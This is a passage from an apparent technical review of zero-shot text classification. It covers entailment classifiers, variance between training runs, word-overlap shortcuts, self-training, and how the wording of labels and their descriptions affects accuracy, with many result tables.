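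| Method | Yahoo topics | Emotion | Situation | AG News | SST-2 | Snips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common label | 10.0 | 5.9 | 11.0 | 25.0 | 50.9 | 17.7 |
| Dataless method | 28.6 | 8.0 | 26.0 | 73.3 | 55.5 | 63.4 |
| Entailment, RTE | 43.8 | 12.6 | 37.2 | 56.7 | 52.5 | 56.4 |
| Entailment, FEVER | 40.1 | 24.7 | 21.0 | 78.3 | 71.7 | 69.4 |
| Entailment, MNLI (best run) | 49.1 | 19.9 | 14.5 | 77.7 | 67.5 | 77.6 |
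| Next sentence, text first | 50.6 | 16.5 | 25.8 | 72.1 | 73.9 | 73.4 |
| Next sentence, label first | 53.1 | 16.1 | 19.9 | 78.3 | 79.7 | 81.3 |

When the label comes first, the untuned model matches or beats every entailment model on Yahoo topics, AG News, SST-2 and Snips, even though the MNLI row shows the best of several training runs. When the text comes first, it beats that run on Yahoo topics and SST-2 but falls behind on AG News and Snips. The order may matter because some pairs read more naturally in one order than the other. For example, the request "play the god that failed on vimeo" makes sense after "I want to play music", and the model chose the right label in that order but chose "add to playlist" when the request came first.

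In next-sentence prediction, a passage taken from elsewhere in the collection is usually about something else, so a model can do well by checking whether two passages share a subject. Topic classification requires a similar skill. Ma and colleagues suggest that BERT learns to distinguish topics and sentiments this way, and that entailment training can weaken this ability. In one of their additional tests, they trained BERT on MNLI and then on CommitmentBank, a small entailment dataset built from naturally occurring discourse. Its accuracy on Yahoo topics was 17.8%, about 35 points below the untuned model's.

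Entailment training seems to help a model reject labels. On situations, where the most common correct answer is the none class, the untuned model and the FEVER model accepted six to eight labels per text on average. The RTE and MNLI models accepted about one, which is much closer to the true number. The untuned model judges only whether a label could come next, which is a looser condition than whether it follows from the text. The RTE model was also the best at recognising the none class, which helps explain its high situation score. Yin and colleagues had attributed that score to a resemblance between the situation pairs and RTE. But accepting few labels isn't enough for a high score, since the MNLI model did the same and scored only 14.5%.

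These results seem to conflict with Sainz and Rigau's test, in which next-sentence prediction did no better than guessing when classifying dictionary definitions by subject area. The texts, label sets and label sentences all differed, so it isn't clear why the method failed there. Aarab's 2026 benchmark doesn't resolve this, because it classifies with the untuned models' vectors instead of next-sentence prediction.

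### Equal entailment scores, unequal classifiers

Ma and colleagues next trained BERT on MNLI five times, varying the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the random seed, which sets the starting weights of the new output layer and the order of the training examples. They kept models that did about equally well on MNLI's own test pairs, then repeated the experiment with RTE. The table shows the lowest, average and highest scores of the five runs, in per cent.

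| Test | MNLI, lowest | MNLI, average | MNLI, highest | RTE, lowest | RTE, average | RTE, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 90.0 | 90.5 | 90.8 | 66.1 | 69.0 | 70.8 |
| Yahoo topics | 26.9 | 39.0 | 50.2 | 11.2 | 20.6 | 28.6 |
| Emotion | 15.7 | 18.1 | 20.5 | 3.5 | 3.8 | 4.4 |
| Situation | 14.5 | 16.2 | 18.7 | 16.9 | 23.0 | 28.3 |
| AG News | 50.0 | 63.7 | 77.7 | 9.1 | 31.1 | 46.4 |
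| SST-2 | 66.1 | 68.6 | 70.9 | 63.9 | 67.0 | 72.0 |
| Snips | 68.4 | 74.1 | 77.6 | 64.3 | 67.5 | 71.3 |

The five MNLI models differ by less than one point on entailment but by 23 points on Yahoo topics and 28 on AG News. A developer who saw only the entailment scores could not tell which model to use. One RTE model got 9.1% on AG News, where guessing would get 25%.

The RTE runs also cast doubt on the 2019 ranking. Yin and colleagues' RTE model scored well above the best of the five new runs on Yahoo topics and situations, but below the worst of them on SST-2 and Snips. Its lead over the other entailment models on topics and situations may therefore reflect one lucky run or unusual settings. An agency that picked RTE because of the 2019 table and trained its own model could easily have got half the accuracy.

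Ma and colleagues see this as an instance of underspecification, which means that the training data leave open which of several equally accurate rules a model learns. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, give a simple case. They fine-tuned the language model Llama 3.1 8B on 200 examples in which two numbers lead to a third, such as 5 and 9 to 7. Two rules fit every example:

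*f*(*x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>) = *x*<sub>1</sub> + 2

*f*(*x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>) = *x*<sub>2</sub> − 2

For 17 and 5, the rule that uses the first number gives 19, while the rule that uses the second gives 3. Although the arithmetic favoured neither rule, the model's answers on new pairs like this matched the first-number rule 65.3% of the time and the second-number rule 34.7%.

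Entailment data can similarly fit more than one rule. "The airline's profits doubled last year" entails "The airline made a profit", and the two sentences share most of their important words. A model that relies on meaning and a model that counts shared words would both get this pair right, but they would disagree about the tremor report and "This text is about natural disaster", which share no words. Ma and colleagues didn't work out which rules their five models had learned, so this explanation of the spread is plausible but unconfirmed. They also varied the training settings as well as the seed, so their results can't be used to determine how much of the spread was due to chance.

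To reduce the variation between runs, Ma and colleagues split the Yahoo topics into two groups of five, used labelled questions from one group to decide which version of each MNLI model to keep, and tested that version on the other group. The standard deviation across five runs fell from 10.5 points to 2.7 on Yahoo, and from 11.0 to 3.8 on AG News, which had two labels in each group. Each test now covered only half of the labels, which may account for some of the improvement, and they don't report how much the runs varied on the same half without this selection.

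The remedy needs labelled texts, but they don't have to cover the labels in the test. The news agency could use it when adding "natural disaster", because it already has labelled reports on sport and business. Someone with no labelled texts couldn't use it. Under Aarab's definition, a classifier that used the remedy would no longer be zero-shot.

Entailment scores are of some use in predicting classification accuracy, since the cross-encoders in Aarab's benchmark that judge entailment better also tend to classify better. But that comparison covers different networks and training data, and it averages over 22 datasets, which hides swings on any one of them. When runs of one network have nearly equal entailment scores, those scores give little basis for predicting which run will classify better.

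Repeating a test with a finished model does not measure how much results vary between training runs. In *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment* (2026), GPT-5 and three other large language models of its generation sorted policy texts into five categories. Changing the random seed used to generate the answers changed macro F1 by at most 0.003, but the models' weights stayed the same. Similarly, a downloaded entailment classifier gives the same answer each time it is given the same input, but it comes from a single training run, and another run might have produced a model that answers differently.

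### Single words that change the answer

Particular words can predict the answer in an entailment dataset surprisingly well. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) describes a small network trained on the hypotheses of the entailment dataset SNLI without their premises. It was right 61.6% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. In *SEA-NLI* (2026), a rule that only measures how many words the premise and hypothesis share reached a weighted F1 score of 57.0% on a newly collected set of pairs. The rule scored 39.7% on a hard version made by filtering the data.

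Ma and colleagues found signs of such cues in their classifiers. The FEVER model gave "I want to rate a book" a probability of 0.14 for the input "rate current essay a zero". The probability rose to 0.63 when they changed "zero" to "one", and to 0.76 when they changed it to "five". In FEVER, the evidence refutes the claim in 407 pairs containing "zero" and supports it in 122. The model had apparently learned to treat "zero" as a sign of non-entailment.

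A similar imbalance may have affected SST-2. The label sentences were "The movie is great" and "The movie is terrible", and "great" is much more frequent than "terrible" in all three entailment datasets. All three models tended to call negative sentences positive. (Other wordings gave different scores, a problem that goes beyond sentiment.)

Ma and colleagues randomly shuffled the words in each input to test how far the models relied on words alone. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, and the share of predictions that stayed the same.

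| Model | Change, Yahoo topics | Change, AG News | Change, SST-2 | Same (%), Yahoo topics | Same (%), AG News | Same (%), SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next sentence, label first | −5.1 | +0.4 | −13.5 | 67.2 | 82.7 | 75.9 |
| RTE | −2.0 | +0.3 | +0.6 | 77.5 | 90.0 | 94.5 |
| FEVER | −7.2 | +0.5 | −9.5 | 64.6 | 90.6 | 82.3 |
| MNLI | +1.6 | +2.7 | −6.4 | 54.8 | 84.9 | 84.4 |

The evidence is mixed for Ma and colleagues' conclusion that shuffling words makes little difference and that the models may be relying on shallow word patterns. Accuracy on AG News hardly changed, but this isn't necessarily a fault, since a person could also recognise a sports report from its jumbled words. Word order matters more for sentiment, and there three of the four models lost between 6 and 14 points. The fourth, RTE, had little accuracy to lose, since it was right only 52.5% of the time with the words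 in order.

A model's predictions can also shift a lot while its accuracy barely changes. The MNLI model was slightly more accurate on Yahoo questions when their words were shuffled, but it changed its answer to almost half of them. Word order therefore affected its predictions, although the original order didn't help it find the right topic.

### A restaurant that the text doesn't mention

Other errors depend on small details of wording. The correct label for the Snips request "make me a reservation in tn somewhere nearby for a party of 4" is "book a restaurant", but the MNLI model gave "I want to book a restaurant" a probability of only 0.012. When Ma and colleagues changed "restaurant" to "place", the probability rose to 0.918. Keeping "restaurant" but changing the end of the request to "for eating" raised it to 0.797.

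A score of 0.012 is defensible as a judgement of entailment. Four people could want a hotel or a bowling lane, so the request doesn't guarantee that anyone wants a restaurant. Classification is easier because one label on the list is assumed to be right. A person would readily choose "book a restaurant", since none of the other six Snips labels involves a reservation.

The difference can be put in terms of probability. If *P*(*y* | *x*) is the chance that label *y* is true of text *x*, entailment requires it to be close to 1. Choosing exactly one label from the set *L* depends on how that chance compares with the others:

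*P*(*y* | *x*, one label in *L* is right) = *P*(*y* | *x*) / Σ<sub>*y′* ∈ *L*</sub> *P*(*y′* | *x*)

Suppose 60% of such requests are for restaurants and the other six labels together account for 1%. A strict judge of entailment should reject the restaurant label, because that label would be wrong 40% of the time. But a classifier choosing among the seven labels should pick it with a confidence of 0.60 / 0.61, or about 98%.

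Choosing the label with the highest entailment score failed here because "add to playlist" scored 0.017. The method should still work when scores are low, since a low score can be the highest. But entailment training does little to teach a model to rank hypotheses that don't follow from the text by how plausible they are, so when every label scores very low, their order may mean little.

The two kinds of error can also be hard to tell apart. All three entailment models classified "book a bakery for lebanese on january 11th 2032" as "rate a book". Ma and colleagues suggest that the word "book" misled them. But the correct label, "I want to book a restaurant", also contains that word, and a bakery isn't strictly a restaurant, so the models may have rejected the label for the same reason as before.

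This can affect results across a whole dataset. *EpiLens* (2026) applied a DeBERTa-v3 entailment classifier to the titles and abstracts of 214 papers on epidemics. Each score was the number of labels shared by the predicted and correct sets, divided by the number of distinct labels in the two sets combined. The entailment classifier averaged 0.709 for the region a paper covers but 0.018 for the type of data. Two classifiers trained on labelled abstracts averaged about 0.6 for region.

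Most of the papers belonged to the "traditional" data category, which includes case counts and hospital admissions, but the entailment classifier almost never assigned that label. Labeling every paper "traditional" would have done far better on data types than the classifier did. The researchers point out that a paper reporting case counts has no reason to describe them as traditional, whereas abstracts usually name the place they study. Replacing the label names with definitions lowered the scores on most tasks.

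### Training against word overlap

If word overlap is the problem, training a model not to rely on it should improve classification. Ma and colleagues measured that reliance with HANS, a set of entailment pairs in which the hypothesis reuses words from the premise. In an example from *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025), "The judge and the president advised the scientist" does not entail "The scientist advised the judge", although every word of the second sentence appears in the first. HANS also includes hypotheses that are an unbroken stretch of the premise or a complete grammatical unit within it, and both kinds can mislead a model. "The judge near the scientist slept" contains "the scientist slept", and "If the judge resigned, the president spoke" contains "the judge resigned", but neither premise entails the shorter sentence.

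Half of the pairs are entailed, so a model that always predicts entailment scores 50%. BERT trained on MNLI scored 53.0%. It predicted entailment for nearly all of the entailed pairs and about 93% of the others.

Ma and colleagues tried three remedies. Data augmentation adds training pairs with altered grammar, such as sentences whose subject and object have changed places. Reweighting uses a second model that sees only features of word overlap. If that model gives the correct answer *y* a probability of *b*(*y*), the pair counts in training with the weight

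*w* = 1 − *b*(*y*)

A pair that overlap alone solves with 90% confidence therefore counts for a tenth as much as one that it gets completely wrong. The bias product keeps every pair but combines the main model's probability *p* with that of the overlap model during training:

*p̂*(*y*) = *p*(*y*) *b*(*y*) / Σ<sub>*y′*</sub> *p*(*y′*) *b*(*y′*)

When *b* already favours the right answer, the main model gains little by learning the same cue. After training, the main model is used without *b*. The table compares the results with those from ordinary MNLI training, in per cent. The columns for entailed and non-entailed pairs are averages over the three kinds of HANS pair.

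| Training | HANS | Entailed pairs | Non-entailed pairs | Yahoo topics | Emotion | Situation | AG News | SST-2 | Snips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, best run | 53.0 | 98.8 | 7.2 | 49.1 | 19.9 | 14.5 | 77.7 | 67.5 | 77.6 |
| Ordinary, average of five runs | – | – | – | 39.0 | 18.1 | 16.2 | 63.7 | 68.6 | 74.1 |
| Data augmentation | 67.3 | 90.8 | 43.7 | 47.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 74.3 | 73.1 | 76.6 |
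| Reweighting | 64.5 | 76.3 | 52.8 | 43.4 | 21.8 | 23.5 | 71.7 | 68.6 | 71.6 |
| Bias product | 65.4 | 77.8 | 53.0 | 48.5 | 23.0 | 22.3 | 75.6 | 69.8 | 72.7 |

All three methods raised the HANS score by 11 to 14 points, but Ma and colleagues saw no real improvement in classification. The new models did worse than the best ordinary run on Yahoo topics, AG News and Snips, and mostly better on the other three datasets. Their averages over all six datasets were within a point of the original.

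That baseline is demanding, though, because it was the best of several runs, while each new method has only one score. All three methods beat the average of the five ordinary runs by 4 to 12 points on Yahoo topics and AG News. But their scores still lie within the range of those runs, so they don't establish a gain either. Because results vary so much between runs, each method would need several runs to show whether it helps.

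Both methods leave much room for improvement on HANS. With reweighting, the model rejected about half of the non-entailed pairs, but also almost a quarter of the entailed ones. After data augmentation, it correctly classified 87% of the non-entailed pairs of the judge-and-scientist kind, which the altered sentences resemble, but fewer than a quarter of those of the other two kinds. Even a model with a perfect score on HANS might fail to infer a restaurant from a reservation.

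### Word cues in newer models

Better pre-training reduces reliance on word overlap. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) trained BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI three times each. BERT averaged 52.4% on HANS, almost the same as in 2021, while RoBERTa averaged 74.5%.

They also tested whether cues in the data affect a classifier's answers. A language model proposed cues, such as a high share of common words or a negation in the hypothesis, and wrote each one as a small program. For cues associated with a particular answer in MNLI, another language model edited the sentences to remove the cue while keeping the relation between premise and hypothesis. If the probability of the associated answer then fell, the classifier had been using the cue. BERT used nine of the ten cues that survived the earlier checks, and RoBERTa used six. One cue that was strongly linked to an answer in MNLI had no effect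 on either classifier, so a biased dataset doesn't always produce an equally biased classifier.

Their best correction raised BERT's HANS score by 12.6 points, but its accuracy on SNLI stayed at about 80%. As in 2021, the gain didn't carry over even to another entailment dataset.

Much larger models can learn the same shortcut. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on a small part of MNLI. Both scored 92% to 93% on MNLI's test pairs and over 99% on the entailed pairs in HANS, but only 39.2% and 45.1% on the non-entailed ones. Training on the full dataset might have produced better results, because more possible rules fit a small training set. Adding descriptions of good and bad reasoning to the training raised the scores on non-entailed pairs to 47.5% and 50.3%.

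Models also have this difficulty without fine-tuning. In *Analyzing Large Language Models on Japanese Focus Particle Inference* (2026), GPT-5.2 answered 85.1% of the questions correctly without any training examples, the highest score among the models tested. All of the models still had trouble with pairs of sentences that are close in meaning but don't entail each other. However, these are tests of entailment, and the 2021 results give good reason not to infer classification accuracy from an entailment score.

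### Self-training on unlabelled texts

A more successful response was to adapt the classifier to its new task without human labelling. Gera, Halfon and colleagues (2022), in *Zero-Shot Text Classification with Self-Training*, reasoned that an entailment model has not been trained to compare the labels in a set with one another, or to handle the kind of sentence a template produces. They trained the model further on its own most confident predictions.

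The method starts with up to 10,000 unlabelled texts from the target dataset. The entailment model scores every label for every text. If *c* is the best label for text *u* and *c′* is the runner-up, confidence is the gap between their scores:

*δ*(*u*) = *S*(*u*, *c*) − *S*(*u*, *c′*)

A text that scores 0.9 for joy, 0.3 for guilt and 0.1 for anger has a gap of 0.6 between its two highest scores. For each label, the program takes the texts with the largest gaps, up to 1% of the collection, and pairs them with that label as examples of entailment. It pairs the same texts with a randomly chosen wrong label as examples of contradiction. The model trains on these pairs, and the procedure runs a second time with the improved model.

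Texts that the model classifies confidently often contain an obvious clue, so training on them could strengthen its reliance on word cues. To prevent this, the program hides the word closest in meaning to the label. In "I was thrilled when my paper was accepted", it hides "thrilled", so the model has to predict joy from the paper's acceptance. The table shows the percentage accuracy of three entailment models, all trained on MNLI. ISEAR is an emotion dataset.

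| Model | Average of eight datasets, before | After | Yahoo topics, before | After | ISEAR, before | After, no words hidden | After, words hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 61.9 | 71.7 | 48.3 | 61.0 | 56.0 | 48.0 | 65.3 |
| DeBERTa | 63.5 | 72.8 | 43.5 | 62.0 | 58.5 | 52.2 | 59.5 |
| RoBERTa | 57.4 | 70.9 | 35.9 | 59.8 | 52.0 | 48.1 | 56.7 |

Self-training raised average accuracy by 9 to 14 points and brought the models' scores closer together. On Yahoo topics, the gap between the best and worst models fell from 12 points to 2. This suggests that adaptation can make the choice of starting model matter less, but the result isn't directly comparable with Ma and colleagues' experiment because the models are different networks rather than repeated runs of one.

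Word cues can make self-training harmful. On ISEAR, self-training without the word-hiding step left all three models worse at recognising emotions than they were at the start. On the other datasets, hiding words made less difference and sometimes lowered accuracy slightly.

The gains from self-training carry over only to similar tasks. Self-training BART on one topic dataset usually improved its performance on the others, but self-training it on Amazon reviews lowered its accuracy on the emotion dataset ISEAR by 19 points.

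Park and Lee (2022) explicitly present self-training in *LIME* as an answer to Ma and colleagues. They use BART to label the entire test set, discard labels with confidence below 50%, and train a new BERT classifier on the rest. (They define confidence as a softmax over entailment probabilities. With four labels, that could never exceed 48%, so no label would pass the threshold, and they presumably used the raw scores instead.) F1 rose from 68.0% to 79.7% on five groups of newsgroup posts, from 79.9% to 87.2% on AG News, from 80.1% to 92.2% on DBpedia's encyclopedia entries and from 94.8% to 95.2% on Yelp reviews. Park and Lee describe the gain as consistently about 10 points, but on Yelp it was only 0.4 points.

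They started from a single entailment model, so they showed that accuracy was higher but didn't test whether it varied less between runs. Like the agency's first classifier, the new one needs further training before it can handle another category.

Both methods are zero-shot in that nobody labels a text, but they need more than a list of categories. The label set has to be final before training begins, and the user needs a collection of texts like those to be classified. Park and Lee's program has access to all the test texts in advance. Gera and colleagues take their texts from a separate training set, which is closer to what a news agency with an archive could do.

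The archive would have to resemble their datasets in other ways. Every text in the datasets belongs to exactly one label, and in seven of the eight datasets the labels are equally common. A real archive of 10,000 reports might contain only 50 about natural disasters, so if the program filled its quota of 100 examples for that label, at least half would be wrong.

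## How the wording of labels changes the result

Every classifier described so far compares a text with words that someone chose to represent a category. If *v*(*y*) is the wording for label *y* and *s* is the model's score, the classifier picks

*ŷ* = argmax<sub>*y* ∈ *L*</sub> *s*(*x*, *v*(*y*))

The wording *v* is part of the classifier, and it can be wrong even when the model behind *s* is good. Two editors at the agency could agree on exactly which reports belong under "natural disaster" but word the label differently and get different results from the same model.

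A label's name alone can be ambiguous. "Business" can mean commerce, a single company or somebody's private affairs. It is unclear whether "natural disaster" includes droughts, or whether a report on a port's income lost in a storm belongs there or under "business". "Water" could cover texts about water or only those about people who need it. A template can resolve the ambiguity in "water" because it supplies the question the classifier has to answer. A definition can, at least in principle, specify which sense of "business" is meant and what counts as a "natural disaster".

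### Names against WordNet definitions

Yin and colleagues tested label names alone, WordNet definitions alone, and the two together. The table shows the results as percentages, using accuracy for topics and weighted F1 for emotions and situations.

| Model | Topic, names | Topic, definitions | Topic, both | Emotion, names | Emotion, definitions | Emotion, both | Situation, names | Situation, definitions | Situation, both |
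|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 44.9 | 14.5 | 43.8 | 12.4 | 3.4 | 12.6 | 37.7 | 14.1 | 37.2 |
| FEVER | 42.0 | 25.3 | 40.1 | 26.7 | 18.7 | 24.7 | 24.5 | 19.2 | 21.0 |
| MNLI | 43.4 | 17.2 | 37.9 | 21.2 | 16.8 | 22.3 | 14.7 | 11.8 | 15.4 |
| Ensemble | 48.4 | 26.0 | 45.7 | 18.3 | 9.0 | 25.2 | 38.3 | 14.4 | 38.0 |

Label definitions scored lower than label names in all twelve comparisons. With the RTE model, definitions scored 14.5% on topics, where guessing scores 10%. Adding definitions to names lowered the score in eight of the twelve cases, and the only large gain was for the ensemble on emotions.

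The 2019 scores usually quoted for these models come from the version that combines label names with definitions. With names alone, the three models' topic scores are within 3 points of each other instead of 6, so the definitions caused part of the apparent difference between the source datasets.

Yin and colleagues don't explain why definitions did so badly, but their hypotheses suggest some reasons. "Sports" became "this text is about an active diversion requiring physical exertion and competition". A question about next season's transfers is clearly about sport, but a strict reader could doubt that it fits that description. "Anger" was defined first as a strong emotion, which fits joy equally well, and only then as a feeling directed at a grievance. Definitions also tend to share fewer words with the texts, which would hurt a model that relies on word overlap. ZED did well with WordNet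 definitions, but it had trained on them, while these entailment models had trained on ordinary sentences.

### Three templates for film reviews

In an appendix, Ma and colleagues compare three ways of asking whether a film review in SST-2 is positive or negative. Scores are accuracy in per cent.

| Model | "The movie is great" or "terrible" | "The movie is good" or "bad" | "The person feels good" or "bad" |
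|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned BERT | 79.7 | 78.9 | 69.3 |
| RTE | 52.5 | 52.6 | 63.5 |
| MNLI | 67.5 | 75.8 | 78.3 |
| FEVER | 71.7 | 78.3 | 82.9 |

The sentence about a person gave all three entailment models their best scores, each about 11 points higher than with the first wording, even though it seems the least natural for a film review. For untuned BERT, it was by far the worst of the three wordings.

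The wording also affects which model scores best. Untuned BERT beats the FEVER model by 8 points with the first pair of sentences and trails it by almost 14 with the last. Ma and colleagues' finding that entailment training doesn't help on SST-2 therefore depends on the template used in their main test.

Replacing "great" and "terrible" with "good" and "bad" raised the MNLI and FEVER scores by 8.3 and 6.6 points. This fits the paper's suggestion that the models favoured "great" because it is much more common than "terrible" in entailment data, though the paper gives no counts for "good" and "bad". Someone with no labelled reviews could not have told which template to use.

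### Near-synonyms and wrong names

Label names can matter as much as the template. In *Unsupervised Label Refinement Improves Dataless Text Classification*, Chu, Stratos and Gimpel (2020) trained RoBERTa as an embedding model on 300,000 pairs of documents and categories from Wikipedia, Stack Exchange and Reddit. They then classified AG News with six sets of names for its four categories. The last column gives the accuracy after a correction step explained below.

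| World | Sports | Business | Sci/Tech | Accuracy (%) | After refinement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| world | sports | business | science technology | 69.9 | 70.7 |
| international | health | finance | technology | 55.9 | 78.3 |
| world politics | sports | business and finance | science and technology | 71.6 | 78.4 |
| world news | health | business | science and technology | 49.9 | 70.2 |
| world | health and sports | commerce | science technology | 55.0 | 70.9 |
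| world news | sports | finance | science | 68.8 | 76.1 |

Accuracy ranges from 49.9% to 71.6% across the label sets, which Chu and colleagues present as evidence that such classifiers are fragile. But the three lowest scores all come from sets that call sports "health" or "health and sports", and "health" is the wrong name for a sports section. The three sets that use only "sports" differ by less than 3 points, so the example is stronger evidence that one bad name can lower accuracy than that the choice between near-synonyms matters.

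A larger test varied the label names several hundred times on each of three datasets. Chu and colleagues describe all the alternatives as similar in meaning. These are the accuracies, in per cent, when the model compares vectors by cosine similarity.

| Dataset | Official names | Average of alternatives | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 74.0 | 69.6 | 81.9 |
| DBpedia | 84.6 | 79.4 | 87.5 |
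| Yahoo topics | 52.3 | 43.8 | 53.3 |

The official label names beat the average alternative on every dataset, and they were close to the best on DBpedia and Yahoo. On AG News, better names would have added 8 points, but finding them required knowing the correct answers.

One remedy is to use several sets of label names instead of choosing one. Chu and colleagues wrote ten sets for each dataset and added up the scores. Accuracy rose from 74.0% to 79.1% on AG News and from 52.3% to 54.5% on Yahoo topics, and stayed at 84.6% on DBpedia. The agency could do the same in a few minutes, but a cross-encoder would need ten times as many passes.

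The refinement step in the first table corrects the names with unlabelled texts. It starts from the vector *v<sub>y</sub>* of each label's name and assigns every text to the nearest label. It then moves each label halfway towards the average vector of its texts:

*r<sub>y</sub>* = ½ (*v<sub>y</sub>* + average of *e<sub>t</sub>* over the texts *t* assigned to *y*)

Here *e<sub>t</sub>* is the vector of text *t*. The program repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. When the sports label is called "health", many sports reports are presumably still assigned to it because the other three names fit even worse, and these reports pull the label's vector towards sport. With refinement, one set with the wrong name rose from 55.9% to 78.3%, while the official names reached 70.7%. Like self-training, the method needs a final label set and a collection of texts to classify.

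### Training on descriptions

In *The Benefits of Label-Description Training for Zero-Shot Text Classification*, Gao, Ghosh and Gimpel (2023) write a few short texts about each label and fine-tune a model on them. This method needs no texts from the task.

Their classifier uses RoBERTa to predict a missing word. It adds "Question: What is the topic of this article? Answer:" and a blank to a news report, then checks which of "world", "sports", "business" and "tech" is most likely to fill the blank. During training, a description of a label replaces the report. The label "sports" has six descriptions: the word itself, three related terms such as "racing", a dictionary definition and the first sentence of a Wikipedia article. The four labels give 24 training examples, and the smaller RoBERTa makes 90 passes over them. For sentiment, the descriptions are words such as "awful" and short sentences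 such as "It was terrible."

The table gives the results for the larger RoBERTa, in per cent. The spread is the standard deviation over 14 templates and, for results after training, also over three random seeds.

| Dataset | Labels | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Spread before | Spread after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 4 | 68.0 | 79.4 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Yahoo topics | 10 | 47.7 | 60.8 | 8.2 | 2.1 |
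| DBpedia | 14 | 63.9 | 86.6 | 9.7 | 3.0 |
| Yelp, five ratings | 5 | 38.7 | 51.3 | 7.8 | 2.4 |
| SST, five ratings | 5 | 35.0 | 49.2 | 7.7 | 1.6 |
| Yelp, positive or negative | 2 | 70.6 | 94.6 | 15.7 | 1.8 |
| SST-2 | 2 | 63.7 | 91.3 | 14.3 | 2.0 |
| Amazon reviews | 2 | 67.5 | 94.1 | 13.7 | 1.3 |
| IMDb reviews | 2 | 74.1 | 92.1 | 17.0 | 1.2 |
| Average | | 58.8 | 77.7 | 11.3 | 2.3 |

The larger model gained 19 points on average, and the smaller model gained 17, rising from 54.7% to 72.2%. Four of the nine datasets involve the same task, classifying reviews as positive or negative, and share one set of descriptions. The larger model gained an average of 24 points on these four and 15 on the other five. The choice of template also matters much less after training, except on AG News.

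Gao and colleagues trained both models on descriptions of four other labels, all newsgroup topics, to check whether the gain came merely from learning the format. The smaller model's average rose by only 4 points and the larger one's fell by 1, so most of the gain comes from describing the right labels.

Some of the effect of label wording may have little to do with meaning. Before training, the model rarely predicted "neutral" or the extreme ratings on the five-point SST scale. Gao and colleagues think this is partly because "good" and "bad" are more common words than "great" and "terrible". Training on equal numbers of descriptions per label counteracts this, and F1 for "very positive" rose from 12.1 to 58.0.

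The "World" label in AG News covers international news, a sense that neither its dictionary definition nor its Wikipedia sentence captures. Gao and colleagues left the descriptions unchanged to show how the method performs in realistic conditions. F1 for "World" still rose by almost 20 points, more than for any other AG News label.

### Other kinds of text, and what counts as unseen

Label descriptions can help across different kinds of text because they aren't taken from any of those texts. Chang and colleagues found with their newsgroups that a classifier trained on labelled posts can pick up clues about who wrote them and where. A description such as the first sentence of a Wikipedia article on sport doesn't contain those clues.

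To test this, Gao and colleagues relabelled Yahoo questions with AG News's four categories and compared training on descriptions with ordinary training on labelled texts from the other source. They did the same with five-point ratings from Yelp and SST. Training on descriptions did better in three of the four comparisons when ordinary training used 10 labelled texts per label, and in two when it used 100. A model trained on 500 AG News reports per label still did worse on Yahoo questions than one trained on descriptions alone.

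Whether a described label is still unseen depends on how "unseen" is defined. The results count as zero-shot by the rule in Aarab's benchmark, because no labelled text from the task is used in training. But the model does train on texts paired with the correct label. These texts are clearly descriptions when the labels are topics, whereas a sentiment text like "A horrendous experience." marked "very negative" could easily be a real review, which makes it a labelled example written by a researcher.

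In another test, Gao and colleagues dropped the template and the label words and put a new output layer on the model, so that labels were again just numbers. After training on the descriptions, the larger model averaged 71.5%, compared with 58.8% for the untrained model with its template. For the agency's first classifier, half a dozen descriptions of "natural disaster" might have been enough to start training the missing row. However, adding a label this way requires retraining the model, which an entailment model avoids.

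Large models can use label descriptions without training. Gao and colleagues put all the descriptions into GPT-3.5's prompt and tested it on 1,000 texts from each of nine datasets. Accuracy rose on every dataset, by an average of 5 points. The largest gain was on DBpedia, from 70.1% to 84.2%.

### Label knowledge written by a large model

A large model can also write the descriptions. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Centric Knowledge Retrieval for Zero-Shot Text Classification*, gave GPT-5.6 Sol a list of labels and a description of the task, but no texts to classify. The model wrote a definition and keywords for each label, and rules for telling apart labels that people might confuse. For example, a rule could assign algorithms and software to computer science, and circuits and devices to electrical engineering.

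A much smaller model then classifies the texts with these notes. For each text, a search program ranks the labels twice, once by how similar the definition's vector is to the text's and once by matching words with the label's name and keywords. It combines the two ranks into one score:

*q*(*y*) = 1 / (*c* + rank by meaning) + *λ* / (*c* + rank by words)

The constant *c* limits the advantage of ranking first, and *λ* sets the weight of the second ranking. The small model receives the 15 highest-ranked labels with their definitions, and up to five boundary rules about pairs of those labels that seem relevant to the text.

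BANKING77 has 77 kinds of request from bank customers, many of them very similar. Accuracy is in per cent.

| What the small model gets | Qwen3.5-4B | Ministral-3-3B |
|---|---|---|
| All label names | 68.77 | 61.17 |
| All names, with descriptions from an earlier method | 72.95 | 65.91 |
| 15 labels with definitions | 77.05 | 67.76 |
| 15 labels with definitions and boundary rules | 77.45 | 73.44 |
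| One labelled example per label | 74.84 | 71.62 |
| Similar labelled examples | 75.29 | 70.26 |

The written knowledge helped both models more than labelled examples did. Boundary rules added only 0.4 points for Qwen, so nearly all of its improvement came from definitions and a shorter list. For Ministral, the weaker model, they added almost 6 points. The relevance of the rules also mattered, since Qwen did slightly worse with five randomly chosen rules than with none.

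GPT-5.6 Sol scored 86.01% when it classified the requests itself, so its notes closed about half of the gap between it and Qwen. Writing the notes cost $3.40. After that, classifying a thousand requests with Qwen cost about 6 cents, compared with $4.11 with GPT-5.6 Sol, so the savings cover the cost of the notes after roughly 840 requests.

The notes can draw only on the usual meanings of the label names and on whatever else the large model learned in training. BANKING77 dates from 2020, so GPT-5.6 Sol's pre-training data may include its labelled examples. The model would have no such examples for the agency's own categories, so its notes on where the editors draw the line would be guesses. *What is a protest anyway?* (2025) also raises the possibility that drafting rules with a language model makes analysts too confident that the rules are complete.

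### When the definition contradicts the name

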